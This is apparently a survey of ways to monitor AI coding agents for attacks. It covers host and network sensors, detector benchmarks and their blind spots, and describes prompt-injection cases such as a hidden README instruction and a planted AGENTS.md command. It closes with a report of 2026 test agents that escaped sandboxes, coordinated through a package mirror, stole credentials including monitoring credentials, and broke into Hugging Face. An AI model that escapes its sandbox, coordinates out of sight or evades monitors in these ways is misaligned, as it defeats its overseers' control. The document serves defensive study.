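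Two of the ten models in that study shared a base model and differed only in later training, yet the classifier almost always told them apart. This helps someone trying to identify a model, but it is a risk for an operator whose detector was trained on last month's traffic, because an update to the model or the harness could alter the patterns without any change in the agent's task. ANT covers five combinations of agent and model, but its random split doesn't test performance on a new combination.

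Padding hides some of the remaining clues. After McDonald and Bar Or reported their findings, OpenAI and Microsoft began adding text of random length to streamed responses. The researchers measured three defences:

| Defence | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Adding text of random length | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Inserting fake packets | 98.1% | 93.3% |

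This comparison used a model on which the defences worked unusually poorly. Sending tokens in groups of five removed most of the risk for most of the other models tested, while fake packets typically doubled or tripled the traffic. Padding protects users from eavesdroppers, but it weakens an operator's detector if the detector relies on responses from the model. Padding wouldn't hide an agent's direct scan of a website, because that traffic doesn't pass through the model's provider.

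Shared infrastructure causes a different problem, because a sensor beyond a shared proxy would receive a mixture of traffic from several sandboxes. None of the classifiers in these experiments had to separate such a mixture. ANT recorded each run separately, and Pouryousef and colleagues assumed that the observer could tell where each interaction began and ended. Recording at each sandbox's own network interface would avoid much of this difficulty.

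Even telling whether an agent is running is harder on an ordinary office network. Canale and Soulis note that some services resell models from many providers through one address, that relays can offer a provider's model under an unrelated name, and that a model on the user's own machine needs no outside connection. Many agents let users switch between these options by changing one setting. In a small test on one Windows computer, their detector flagged none of the harmless programs built to behave like agents, but when an agent connected only occasionally, the detector found it in about one scan in three.

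## How agents' ordinary tool use affects detection

The number of false alarms a detector raises depends on what harmless agents do. Several groups measured this behavior in 2026, mostly to make agents cheaper to run or easier to train. Much of the behavior they recorded resembles that of an intruder.

### What ordinary work looks like on the host

In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real users' sessions with coding agents, more than 45% of the agents' tool calls were shell commands. A single command can start many processes. In *AI coding agents are running on your machines*, Hernández and Lo Prete (2026) recorded an agent that ran five commands in 10 seconds. The developer received one response, while the kernel recorded 64 `execve` calls, about 13 per command, and several outbound connections.

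The commands also vary widely. *LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026) counted more than 720 different Linux commands in 11,255 agent runs, including package managers, `curl`, `openssl` and the firewall tool `ufw`. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) breaks down 153,496 commands that did more than read or search. Writing files accounted for 34% of them, running Python for 21%, changing file permissions with `chmod` for 7% and deleting files with `rm` for 3%. Intruders also use `chmod` to make programs they have just downloaded executable. Both collections come from tasks for training agents, so the mix in everyday work may differ.

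Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCgroup*, measured longer sessions. They ran Claude Code in containers on software engineering tasks from real repositories, using two models:

| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GLM-4.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 33 | 111 |
| Average length | 5.8 minutes | 10.8 minutes |
| Share of tool time spent in the shell | 81% | 99% |
| Share of shell time spent running tests | 73% | 45% |
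| Runs with a retry loop | 85% | 97% |

A retry loop here means at least three shell calls in a row that run the same test command, and the longest had 56 calls. A rule that treats rapid repetition as a sign of an automated attack would flag most of these runs. Installing packages took roughly another 10% of shell time.

Memory use was just as uneven. It stayed near 185 megabytes between tool calls and jumped when a tool ran, usually for a second or two. In one run it averaged 264 megabytes but peaked at 4,060. Because ordinary tool use causes these jumps, a sudden jump is poor evidence that something is wrong.

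Zheng and colleagues ran the same task three times. The runs took 402, 222 and 259 seconds, and the agent changed different code and a different number of files each time. This is the most important result for anomaly detection, because a profile built from one run would have described the next poorly.

### How existing rules respond

Sophos examined seven days of alerts from customers' Windows machines in June 2026. Counted by machine, rules against credential theft made up 56% of the blocking rules that agents' activity triggered, and rules against suspicious program execution made up 29%. The most common credential rule blocks programs that decrypt passwords and other secrets stored by a browser. In one example, a popular add-on called GStack did this so that Claude Code could operate a browser. Sophos thinks the activity was almost certainly harmless but that it was right to block it.

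Sophos has adjusted one old rule, written to catch mildly disguised PowerShell commands, because agents often format commands the same way. It would keep other rules unchanged, such as those against dumping saved passwords or adding programs that run at startup, which is sensible because those actions are risky whoever performs them. Changing tools after being blocked is now a weaker sign of malicious activity, since Codex did so while downloading an ordinary Python installer. The figures are shares of alerts and omit sessions that raised none, so they can't give a false-positive rate.

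*ADR* (2026) reports that human analysts found real problems, most often exposed credentials, in 34% of the sessions that a company's detection system sent for review. Another 17% were correctly flagged but not malicious, mainly the work of the company's own security testers. The remaining 49% were false alarms, largely from complicated sessions such as the analysis of a large codebase. That ratio is good by the standards of intrusion detection, but it doesn't show how many attacks the system missed.

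Sometimes a full investigation can't establish whether an agent's activity was malicious. Elastic describes a Claude Code session on a Mac in July 2026 that sent a password to a temporary public web address, opened a tunnel from the internet to a program on the laptop, and installed background jobs to keep the tunnel open after a restart. Either a developer testing a private dashboard from outside or an intruder building a way back in might do all of this. Elastic advises analysts to keep such alerts and record both explanations. It treats the number of programs an agent starts only as background information.

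### Harmless and malicious sessions differ mostly in their extremes

King and colleagues compared the system calls in ACE's 1,225 harmless sessions with those in its 1,358 successful attacks. Each cell below gives the harmless figure first and the attack figure second. The 90th percentile is the value that 90% of sessions do not exceed.

| Count per session | Median | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
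|---|---|---|---|
| `openat` | 633 / 674 | 1,832 / 2,482 | 7,652 / 235,186 |
| `execve` | 7 / 7 | 24 / 26 | 63 / 23,453 |
| `connect` | 29 / 31 | 51 / 67 | 259 / 93,907 |
| `clone` | 30 / 30 | 56 / 91 | 420 / 23,493 |
| `sendto` | 24 / 28 | 75 / 74 | 241 / 251 |
| Different paths in `/tmp` | 1 / 2 | 10 / 10 | 37 / 29,961 |
| Different outside IP addresses | 11 / 11 | 13 / 20 | 40 / 41 |

A typical attack looks like a typical harmless session in every row of the table. A typical harmless session tried to open files more than 600 times and contacted 11 outside addresses.

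An alarm that triggers when a session has more than 63 `execve` calls flags about 1% of harmless sessions and fewer than 10% of attacks. If one session in 1,000 were an attack, at most about one alert in 100 would be for an attack. Lowering the threshold to 24 flags about 10% of harmless sessions and probably only a slightly larger share of attacks, which is close to choosing sessions at random.

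The huge values at the 99th percentile probably come mostly from attacks that exhaust the machine's resources, which make up 8% of the total. A simple limit would catch many of those attacks but miss the theft of one credentials file, which needs only a few calls. XGBoost did much better than any single limit by combining many measurements, so it could flag a session with an unusual combination of individually ordinary counts.

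ACE's range for harmless sessions is also narrower than operators should expect. The 10-second session that Hernández and Lo Prete recorded had 64 `execve` calls, one over the 63-call limit. A ten-minute session that runs a test suite dozens of times should go far beyond that, and compiling a large program can start thousands of processes. Long harmless sessions therefore reach the call counts that distinguish ACE's attacks. Operators need to set thresholds from their own sessions, preferably using rates as well as totals. Rates correct for a session's length but not its content, since a session spent mostly on tests has a different mix of calls from one spent reading code.

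### When a detector learns the harness

To check whether their detectors depended on Claude Code, King and colleagues recorded 592 sessions, called ACE-XA, with a different agent. This was Mistral's Devstral 2 model in a small Python harness that they wrote themselves. The sessions included 367 successful attacks and 210 that counted as harmless, and the other 15 were excluded as ambiguous. For each of five attack families, the researchers trained or prompted a detector with ACE sessions from that family and tested it on the new agent. The AUROCs were:

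| Attack family | XGBoost | TabPFN | Qwen3-80B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command injection | 0.941 | 0.487 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Credential theft | 0.718 | 0.418 | 0.993 | 0.605 |
| Unrequested file writes | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.879 |
| Resource exhaustion | 0.806 | 0.872 | 1.000 | 0.961 |
| Persistence | 0.750 | 0.535 | 1.000 | 0.801 |
| Average | 0.842 | 0.662 | 0.998 | 0.849 |

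Llama received only system calls, and the others received both kinds of evidence. TabPFN did worse than guessing on two families. The researchers shuffled one measurement at a time, checked how the score changed, and traced the failure to the number of different paths in `/tmp`. Claude Code writes temporary files there in every session, so the count was never zero in ACE. The Python harness keeps tool results in memory, and the count was zero in 57% of its sessions.

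TabPFN considers all its measurements together, so an unfamiliar value in one can distort the whole classification. XGBoost's decision trees test one measurement at a time and can leave out an unhelpful one. This is a plausible explanation for the gap between the two detectors, and retraining TabPFN without the `/tmp` count would test it. The gap is uncertain, however, because the average standard error within a family was 0.099 for XGBoost and 0.172 for TabPFN.

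The high scores also warrant some caution because the 367 attacks are repeated runs of only 13 designs, which makes the test less varied than its size suggests. Qwen's score of 0.998 is impressive given that its prompt contained just two labelled sessions per family, but it may be partly due to attacks that were easy to recognise.

TabPFN had learned a detail of the harness that was unrelated to attacks. Other detectors could do the same, because popular agents differ in such details. Claude Code runs as a program bundled with Bun, a JavaScript runtime, Gemini CLI runs as a Node.js script, and Codex is a compiled Rust program. An update that moved temporary files from disk to memory could therefore weaken a detector. Operators should test a detector on each harness they use and again after major updates. They should still keep some measurements that depend on the harness, since the `/tmp`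 count also reached nearly 30,000 in some attacks.

### Agent traffic under network intrusion detection

Agents that call remote MCP servers send many automated requests, which might look like malware's regular call-backs. Sohail tested whether standard tools would confuse the two. A Python program, with no language model involved, generated 11 kinds of traffic in a Docker test network, and Suricata, Zeek and RITA monitored the connection to the server.

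Each kind of traffic ran under three conditions: encrypted, decrypted by a proxy, and never encrypted. Every combination had five 60-second runs, 165 in total.

| Traffic | Kinds | Description | Suricata alerts | RITA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person browsing | 1 | Irregular bursts | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary automation | 1 | Background polling, such as health checks | 0 | 0 |
| Simulated malware | 2 | Regular call-backs, normal and fast | 0 | 0 |
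| MCP agents | 7 | One agent pausing to think; several agents at machine speed, with and without 20% jitter; a burst at start-up; HTTP/2; a disguise as a browser; large replies | 0.25 per run for two kinds, only when never encrypted | 0 |

Suricata raised its few alerts because Sohail's traffic generator had left out a header. The average of 0.25 may come from fewer than five runs, because five whole numbers can't have that average.

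The experiment doesn't establish Sohail's conclusion that MCP traffic evades detection. None of the MCP traffic contained an attack, so raising no alert was correct. The seven kinds of traffic would have shown evasion only if some of them had carried something like stolen data.

RITA's scores are no more informative, since the simulated malware also scored 0. Sohail attributes that to the short runs, which left fewer than 12 connection records for each kind of malware, too few for RITA to score. But Sohail treats the same score for agents as a real gap in detection, on the grounds that an agent's pauses are too irregular for RITA to recognise. There are good reasons to doubt this. One kind of agent traffic was highly regular and scored 0 as well. The pauses of the single agent followed a lognormal distribution with parameters 1.5 and 0.5. If these have their usual meaning, in seconds, the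 average pause was

$$e^{1.5 + 0.5^2/2} \approx 5.1 \text{ seconds}.$$

That allows about 12 requests in a minute, so the agent could hardly have left many more connection records than the malware did. The distribution also isn't very skewed, with a Bowley skewness of about 0.17 on a scale from −1 to 1. These recordings are too short to show a real difference between agents, ordinary automation and malware, though recordings of several hours might.

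In the study, Suricata's public rules raised almost no false alarms on simulated agent traffic. On the host, however, at least one of Falco's default rules matched in every ACE session. An operator who used both rule sets unchanged would get an alert from Falco for every session and hardly any from Suricata, and neither set would help to find an attack.

### Baselines for each task or tool

One remedy is to compare each agent only with others doing the same work, because different kinds of agent can use very different amounts of resources. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026) reports peak memory of 99 gigabytes for agents that answered questions from a large local index, 13 gigabytes for web search agents, and 9 to 156 megabytes for coding agents. A single memory limit for all three would be useless. Chen and colleagues tested this remedy on file changes by comparing one shared profile with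 a separate profile for each kind of work.

Even a separate profile has to allow for variation within one kind of work. Zheng and colleagues found that peak memory in shell calls varied by a factor of 13.7 depending on the command, so a baseline for "the shell tool" would have to allow a very wide range of memory use. The number of commands also varies with the model. In *Agentic Repository Mining* (2026), an agent using Anthropic's Sonnet ran about 14 shell commands per task, compared with about 6 for one using a Mistral model.

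A baseline for each type of command, such as running tests or installing packages, looks more promising. It requires a sensor that can link every event to one tool call, which King and colleagues call an open problem. Zheng and colleagues built a wrapper that could serve as a basis for such a sensor. It puts each shell command in its own cgroup and removes the cgroup when the command ends. They replayed the memory use of three recorded runs to test whether their system could share memory fairly. They did not test whether it helps detect attacks, so the wrapper's value for detection is still unknown.

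Baselines can also describe the order of tool calls. *TraceAegis* (2025) gives the example of an agent that refers a patient to two hospital departments and may contact either first. Because valid orders can vary, it learns short sequences that stay stable instead of one fixed order for the whole task. This approach suits an agent with a few specialised tools, but a coding agent does much of its work through one tool, the shell, so the sequence of tool names reveals little about what the agent is doing.

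### Narrower tools and declared intent

Unexpected behaviour would be easier to recognise if agents used single-purpose tools instead of a general shell. A code formatter, for example, does not need to open a network connection. *AgentKernel* (2026) describes a system that builds an allowlist of the system calls a tool call should need, based on the tool's declared behaviour, the agent's permissions and the source of the input. The system loads this allowlist into the kernel as eBPF probes before the tool starts. *ToolGuardian* (2026) describes a related check that compares a tool's description with its observed effects and can report discrepancies such as undeclared network traffic.

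Either approach should help against a tampered MCP package, whose behaviour can change while its description stays the same. Both help less with broad tools, such as one that runs a project's tests, because the tool must be able to run whatever code the tests contain, and the agent may have just written that code.

The agent can also declare what each command is for. In *EPISTEME* (2026), the shell tool requires a type and a reason with every command. The harness rejects badly formed declarations. Otherwise, it runs the command, compares the project's files before and after, and logs any effect that contradicts the declaration, such as a changed file when the agent declared that the command would only inspect files. Comparing files would not reveal that a command read a password and sent it to a stranger, but a system-call log could provide evidence of this.

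A compromised agent could still give a false reason that fits the effects, such as describing an upload of stolen code as a backup. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) argues that this limit is permanent because a system has no record of the user's thoughts. It can confirm afterwards whether a tool call stayed within its budget, but never that the call matched what the user wanted. The paper is right that a system can't be certain of this, but a monitor can be useful without certainty. Asking the user about a few doubtful calls would provide better evidence than the agent's own explanation.

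Zheng and colleagues use a simpler declaration: before running a command, the agent states whether the command will need much memory. Their replayed runs had no live agent, so they did not test whether agents' declarations are accurate.

### Separate identities

Detection rules work better when a monitor knows which program is acting and which service it is contacting. Canale and Soulis tested this by trying to detect agents. They used two rules based only on behaviour, one of which looked for an interpreter with an encrypted connection and a shell among its descendants. Both rules flagged every harmless program built to imitate an agent, while their own detector, which also identified the service, flagged none. The test was small and didn't involve attacks, but it is direct evidence that such identification can remove a whole class of false alarms.

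Sohail proposes that MCP clients identify themselves with a standard label in the TLS handshake, so that a firewall could apply separate rules to agents without decrypting their traffic. The label would help sort legitimate traffic, but malware could copy it, or an attacker's tool could omit it.

According to Hernández and Lo Prete, agents on the host usually run under the user's account with all of its permissions. Giving each agent its own account would let an operator restrict it without restricting the user, and would separate the agent's activity from the user's in the log. Without separate accounts, a monitor has to identify an agent's activity from installation paths and parent processes. Hernández and Lo Prete do this in a rule that raises an alert when any program outside an agent's process family opens the folder where the agent keeps its login tokens.

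Elastic's investigation also found a similar access, in which a command printed Claude Code's login token from the Mac's password store. This turned out to be normal, documented behaviour for Claude Code. A rule that checks which programs launched a command can allow this and still flag an unrelated program that reads the same token. It can't flag an agent that reads the token because of a planted instruction, since the same programs launched that command.

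## Systems that join host, network and model traffic

To tell a planted instruction from a user's request, a monitor needs the text the agent was acting on as well as the commands it ran. Several systems from 2025 and 2026 record both and try to match system calls to the messages that led to them. Their designs are more convincing than their tests, most of which consist of a few staged cases.

### AgentSight

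AgentSight, the system that Zheng and colleagues described in 2025, gets the text from the agent's connection to its model. The harness passes its messages to an encryption library, such as OpenSSL, as plain text. AgentSight attaches eBPF programs to the library's functions, so it needs neither a decrypting proxy nor any change to the agent. It works in four steps:

1. A program on the function `SSL_write` copies each prompt before encryption, and one on `SSL_read` copies each response after decryption. Responses arrive in pieces, which AgentSight reassembles.
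2. Other eBPF programs record kernel events such as program starts, file openings and connections. A filter discards events from any process that doesn't descend from the agent.
3. AgentSight links each response to later events by process, time and content. It checks which process started which, looks for events within 100 to 500 milliseconds of the response, and searches system-call arguments for file names, addresses or commands from the response.
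4. A second language model, prompted to act as a security analyst, reads the linked record and returns an explanation with a confidence score.

In the earlier `python build.py` example, time and content would both link the model's response to the `execve` call that starts Python. But the response might never mention `.env`, so only the process tree would link the response to the read of that file.

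The three clues can leave a cause uncertain, although Zheng and colleagues write that they establish causes definitively. For example, a local MCP server is one long-running process that may handle several requests within half a second. If the requests don't name the files involved, AgentSight can't match each file access to the request that caused it.

In the main case study, the README attack described earlier, a hidden prompt made an agent send out `/etc/passwd` while building a program. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37. The analyst model gave the session a high attack score because the agent's actions didn't fit its stated goal. The other two cases are performance problems. In one, a research agent kept repeating a web search with the same faulty arguments. In the other, six coding agents delayed each other by locking files.

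One success in one attempt doesn't establish a detection rate, since it is compatible with a true-positive rate anywhere from 2.5% to 100% at 95% confidence. The false-positive rate is also unknown, because Zheng and colleagues did not score any harmless sessions. The analyst model might flag some ordinary builds as suspicious, since they also download and run third-party code. Like other language models that read logs, it could also follow instructions planted in them.

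The overhead is better documented. Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLoupe*, measured AgentSight again alongside their own system, using similar tasks in Claude Code:

| Added time | AgentSight, first test | AgentSight, second test | AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a repository | 3.4% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 4.9% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| Compiling | 0.4% | 1.7% | 7.7% |
| Average | 2.9% | 2.9% | 6.7% |

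The averages for AgentSight agree, but the individual figures are uncertain because the first test had only three runs per task and the second had five, and an agent's running time varies a lot even without a monitor. In the first test, the 4.9% for writing code was a difference of 1.1 seconds.

### Following files after the agent has stopped

AgentSight's process filter can miss an attack that the agent sets up but another process starts. In an example from Bao and colleagues, a compromised agent writes a script and adds an entry to the crontab, the list of jobs that the Linux scheduler `cron` runs. An hour later, `cron` starts the script, which opens a remote shell for the attacker. AgentSight discards the scheduler's events because `cron` doesn't descend from the agent, and the delay is far longer than half a second. Only the script and the crontab connect the agent to the attack.

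Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, track such connections by marking processes and files. The agent's own process starts with a mark, which spreads by four rules:

- A new process inherits the mark of the process that created it, and keeps it when it loads another program.
- A marked process that writes to a file marks the file.
- An unmarked process that reads from a marked file becomes marked.
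- When a marked process ends, its parent becomes marked.

A file keeps its mark when it is renamed, because the mark is attached to the inode rather than the name. Agent-Warden also sends every step to a program outside the kernel, which builds a provenance graph. An analyst can follow the graph back from a suspicious process to the agent.

The rules also have a compact mathematical form. Let $\tau$ be a row of zeros and ones, with a 1 for each marked process or file. Each event has a matrix $C$ with a single 1, in the row of the source and the column of the destination. The event changes $\tau$ to

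$$\tau' = \tau \lor (\tau \otimes C),$$

where $\lor$ means "or" and $\otimes$ is matrix multiplication with "or" in place of addition. Take a marked script, an unmarked file and an unmarked `cat` process, so that $\tau = (1,0,0)$. When the script writes to the file, $C$ has its 1 in row 1, column 2, and $\tau$ becomes $(1,1,0)$. When `cat` then reads the file, $\tau$ becomes $(1,1,1)$. If `cat` had read the file before the script wrote to it, `cat` would have stayed unmarked.

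The formula never turns a 1 into a 0, so marks accumulate. In the test scenario, an agent's script wrote a temporary file and renamed it, and an unrelated monitoring script on the host then used `cat` to read it. When `cat` ended, the fourth rule marked the monitoring script. Every file that the monitoring script wrote afterwards would also be marked, even if it had nothing to do with the agent. Cui and colleagues chose this rule to avoid losing track of short-lived processes, and they acknowledge that it can create false links.

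Agent-Warden reconstructed the whole chain in all 120 runs, 30 for each combination of two processor types and two ways of storing the marks. Langfuse, a tool that logs agents at the application layer, recorded nothing after the file left the agent's program. But all 120 runs repeated one scripted scenario, so they show that the mechanism works reliably but don't measure how often it would mark the wrong things on a busy machine. In a separate stress test, Agent-Warden increased running time by 0.2% to 3.5%.

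The tested version doesn't follow network connections or record prompts. It also keeps file marks in memory, so a restart erases them, and the kernel may discard them when memory runs short. The delayed read in the test came tens of seconds after the agent had finished. Depending on the machine, a mark may or may not survive until a `cron` job runs the next day.

AgentLoupe combines this kind of marking with AgentSight's way of reading model traffic. It gives each independent prompt a number, which spreads to processes, files and sockets. A new prompt gets a new number even if the session has loaded a marked file, and AgentLoupe links the new number to the file's. This keeps sessions that read old files from merging into one very large chain.

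In the `cron` attack, AgentLoupe traced the remote shell back to the exchange with the model that had produced the script. In a second test, one session wrote an instruction into `AGENTS.md`, a file of standing instructions for coding agents, and a later session followed it and ran a command that printed "hacked". AgentLoupe linked the two sessions through the file. A useful instruction would produce the same link, so the verdict still depends on the language model that reads the record.

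Bao and colleagues conclude from AgentSight's design that it can't trace either attack to its source, but they didn't run it on the attacks. The inference is sound for `cron`. For `AGENTS.md`, AgentSight might still detect the attack without finding its origin, because a harness normally puts that file's text into the prompt. Bao and colleagues also say they haven't measured how often their labels create false links or miss real ones.

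These systems record an attack without stopping it. *ActPlane* (2026) describes an eBPF system that tracks information similarly but also enforces rules, such as requiring an agent to run the tests before committing code. The system increased running time by between 1.9% and 8.4%.

### Finding unsanctioned agents on company machines

Canale and Soulis also combine host and network evidence, but their detector checks whether an agent is present, not whether it is doing harm. It runs on Windows and takes a snapshot of the machine every hour by default. The host evidence includes running processes, installed software, settings and records of past program use. The network evidence is the list of open connections and the DNS cache, where Windows keeps the results of recent name lookups. The detector identifies known agents and model providers using a catalogue of 39 tools and 184 network destinations.

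The DNS cache supplies the service name that the other two records lack. Windows's connection table might show that `python.exe` is connected to a certain address, but many unrelated sites can share that address. If the cache shows that `api.openai.com` recently resolved to it, the detector can infer that the Python process is using OpenAI's models. If that process has also started a shell, the detector reports a probable agent. Neither a firewall nor a process list could link the process to the service on its own.

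The inference can be wrong, because the cache covers the whole machine and doesn't record which process looked up a name. Another program contacting a different site at the same address would get the same label. Sysmon, Microsoft's system-monitoring tool, can log each lookup with the process that made it. Using it would remove much of the ambiguity and also catch agents that exit between snapshots, but Canale and Soulis didn't test it.

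They tested the detector on 12 synthetic agents and 9 harmless workloads. Most of the agents were short scripts that contacted a real model provider with an invalid key every five seconds and sent harmless commands to a shell. Each detector's result is the majority outcome of five runs:

| Detector | Agents found, of 12 | Harmless workloads flagged, of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Names of known agent programs | 0 | 0 |
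| Interpreter with an encrypted connection and a shell | 9 | 4 |
| Any program with an encrypted connection and a shell | 10 | 4 |
| Canale and Soulis's detector | 12 | 0 |

Both behavioural rules flagged an ordinary `npm install` as well as the three programs built to imitate agents. The detector flagged none of the nine harmless workloads, but with so few tested, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 34%. The researchers had also corrected the detector after earlier runs on the same workloads, in which one version flagged a harmless loop of `git` commands and another missed every agent whose provider shared its addresses with other sites.

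The test was also favourable because the scans ran within seconds of each agent's start. The name in the DNS cache expires within minutes, but a connection can stay open much longer, so an hourly scan would usually miss an agent that keeps one connection open, unless its provider has its own addresses, as Anthropic does.

The detector also missed an agent that used an unlisted relay and one running inside Windows's Linux subsystem, which is a virtual machine. For the same reason, the detector does not cover agents in containers. It therefore complements a sandbox's sensors by finding agents that employees run outside the sandbox.

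### A sensor outside the machine

An attacker who controls a machine's kernel can falsify the records of any sensor running on it. *ClawGuard* (Gan, Wu et al., 2026) avoids this by placing two radio receivers about 2 centimetres from the computer. Processors and memory emit weak radio signals that vary with their work, and a classifier checks these signals for patterns typical of attacks. On 11,800 recordings, it caught all 1,650 attacks and flagged 1.16% of the harmless recordings, with an AUROC of 0.9945. But one of the two frequencies partly reflected how the operating system adjusts the processor's speed, which an attacker with root could change. On new recordings at better-chosen frequencies, ClawGuard caught 90.3% of attacks and wrongly flagged 30% of recordings of background activity. The equipment costs about $1,500, and the classifier may need recalibrating for each machine and as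 conditions change. The receivers pick up signals from the whole computer, so on a server with many sandboxes they would record a mixture. The method might suit a single machine doing very sensitive work, but not a typical cloud service.

### Host and network sensors on the same sessions

No published study appears to have scored a host sensor and a network sensor separately on the same agent sessions. The closest work on the network side compares traffic with the tool-call log. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ShieldNet*, inserted malicious code into real MCP tools without changing the tools' descriptions or normal results. A proxy decrypted the web traffic, and a small language model, trained on about 6,000 examples, read the list of network events. These are some of the results for whole tools:

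| Evidence | Detector | False-positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool inputs and outputs | GPT-5.2 | 1.3% | 0.027 |
| Network traffic | GPT-5.2 | 26.7% | 0.838 |
| Network traffic | ShieldNet | 2.2% | 0.998 |
| Network traffic without decryption | ShieldNet | 89.6% | 0.977 |
| Network traffic | Safe-NID, which flagged everything | 100% | 0.974 |

A detector that flags everything can reach an F1 score of 0.974 only if about 95% of the test cases are malicious. ShieldNet's score of 0.977 without decryption is therefore barely better than flagging everything, and the false-positive rate is far more informative. Much harmless encrypted traffic looked like data theft until the proxy decrypted it.

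The advantage of network traffic over the tool log comes largely from the choice of attacks. Yuan and colleagues kept only attacks that produced network traffic, and they left the tools' visible behaviour unchanged. They also added a signal, such as a ping, to each malicious script to confirm that it had run. An example trace they published contains pings, so ShieldNet may have learned to recognise the added signal. Its success on attack types absent from training doesn't rule this out, because those scripts contained the signal too.

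ShieldNet's "network" evidence also includes model traffic. The decrypted traffic in the same example contains the user's request and the model's tool calls, much the same text that AgentSight reads at the encryption library. The study therefore supports combining model traffic with other connections, but it doesn't measure what packets contribute alone. It also excludes purely local harm such as deleting files, which Yuan and colleagues propose to cover later with host sensors.

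Other collections contain some of the data needed for a direct comparison. King and colleagues found that system calls and application-layer evidence generally work better together than either does alone, but they recorded no packets. Li and colleagues put packets and the agent's log on a shared timeline, but did not include system calls. *Multi-Source Cybersecurity Logs* (Niloy, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) covers host, network and browser activity recorded together in 870 Windows sessions, 70 of them attacks, but people rather than agents carried out the sessions. The paper compares language models before and after training on a mixture of all three sources. Repeating that test with one source removed at a time would be a useful start.

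A fair comparison would also need labels that don't depend on either sensor. King et al. and Yuan et al. both counted only attacks that left the expected evidence in their own records, which excludes attacks that a second sensor might catch.

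## What incidents of 2026 showed about monitoring

Unlike researchers running a controlled experiment, staff in a real incident don't know which sessions are attacks, and they have to decide what an alert means while the agents are still working. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's monitoring had already been producing warnings for weeks, but nobody stopped the agents.

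The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a given flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden string as proof. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its products, to measure the models' full ability. The sandboxes had no direct internet access, but the agents could install software through Artifactory, OpenAI's internal package mirror. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

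OpenAI's technical report dates most of these signals, and Hugging Face's own reports supply the rest:

| Date in 2026 | Signal | Source of the signal | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents exchange messages and reach the internet | Staff on an internal team | The leaders of the July 5 response did not know of the messages |
| June 27 | Port sweep | Security monitoring tool | Staff investigated and let the run continue |
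| July 4–5 | The package mirror breaks down | Monitoring systems | Staff rebuilt the mirror, and testing resumed on July 7 |
| July 9 | Refused connection to the internet | Outbound network controls | The agent found another way out |
| By July 13 | Several related security signals at Hugging Face | Language-model triage | Hugging Face cut off the agents' access |
| July 19 | Unusual identity-related calls | Security monitoring tool | OpenAI began stopping the tests |
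| July 20 | Stolen login keys known to both companies | Contact between the companies | OpenAI connected the two investigations |

The first signal was odd behaviour that staff noticed in May, and the third was a service that stopped working in July. Neither was an ordinary security alert. The July 19 alert came from identity-related calls, which are requests to check or obtain permissions. Host and network sensors may not cover these calls, and cloud services usually record them in their own audit logs.

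### Warnings that people saw

Agents first wrote a file to the mirror on April 20. On May 12, one left a note there asking other agents for a missing file. More agents found such notes and added their own, and the mirror became a message board. By May 26, agents had also exploited a flaw in the mirror to reach the internet. Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed some of the forbidden internet access.

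The port-sweep alert came on June 27, a day after agents had gained administrator rights on the mirror. The responders correctly traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run and found that its agents were using the mirror as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that there was no need to stop the run.

A port sweep is weaker evidence of trouble in a hacking test than in most other sessions, because the agents' job is to attack software. That may explain the decision, although OpenAI doesn't give the reason. But the responders also knew about the message board, which the hacking task didn't justify, because agents in separate sandboxes were not supposed to communicate.

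Heavy use by the agents then made the mirror fail late on July 4. The next day, responders found an unauthorised administrator account and other signs that agents had taken over the mirror. They took it offline, removed the shared login from new sandboxes, blocked the flaw they knew about and brought a rebuilt mirror online early on July 6. Later that day, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new mirror failed, but another succeeded just after midnight on July 8.

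According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders responsible for the July 5 response did not know about the message board, although one team had seen it in May and the on-call responders had identified it in June. A better sensor would not have solved that problem. If the leaders had known about the earlier findings, they might have treated the breakdown as the work of many cooperating agents and kept the tests closed for longer.

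### Activity that raised no alert

OpenAI mentions no internal alert between July 7, when testing resumed, and July 19. In that period, agents set up a new message board, gained root on the virtual machine containing a sandbox, found 14 Hugging Face login keys that their owners had accidentally exposed, and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. They went from running code on one Hugging Face worker to having administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

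The refused connection of July 9 was probably the best chance to catch the agent early. The agent already had root outside its sandbox when it tried to connect, about a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. An alert that combined the refused connection with the root access would have been much harder to dismiss than the port sweep. To raise that alert, OpenAI would have needed a host sensor to detect the change in privileges and a system to match it to the firewall's record.

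The alert on July 19 came at 12:03 UTC, and OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. The agents did a great deal in those five and a half hours:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | The monitoring tool raises an alert |
| 14:43 | Agents use stolen credentials to read 956 secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors |
| 15:59 | Agents gain root on a machine in OpenAI's Kubernetes cluster |
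| 16:48 | An agent creates an administrator account on the mirror |
| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the runs |

OpenAI does not report that the agents used the stolen sensor credentials. The theft still shows why a monitor needs its own logins, and that an accurate alert achieves little when the response takes hours.

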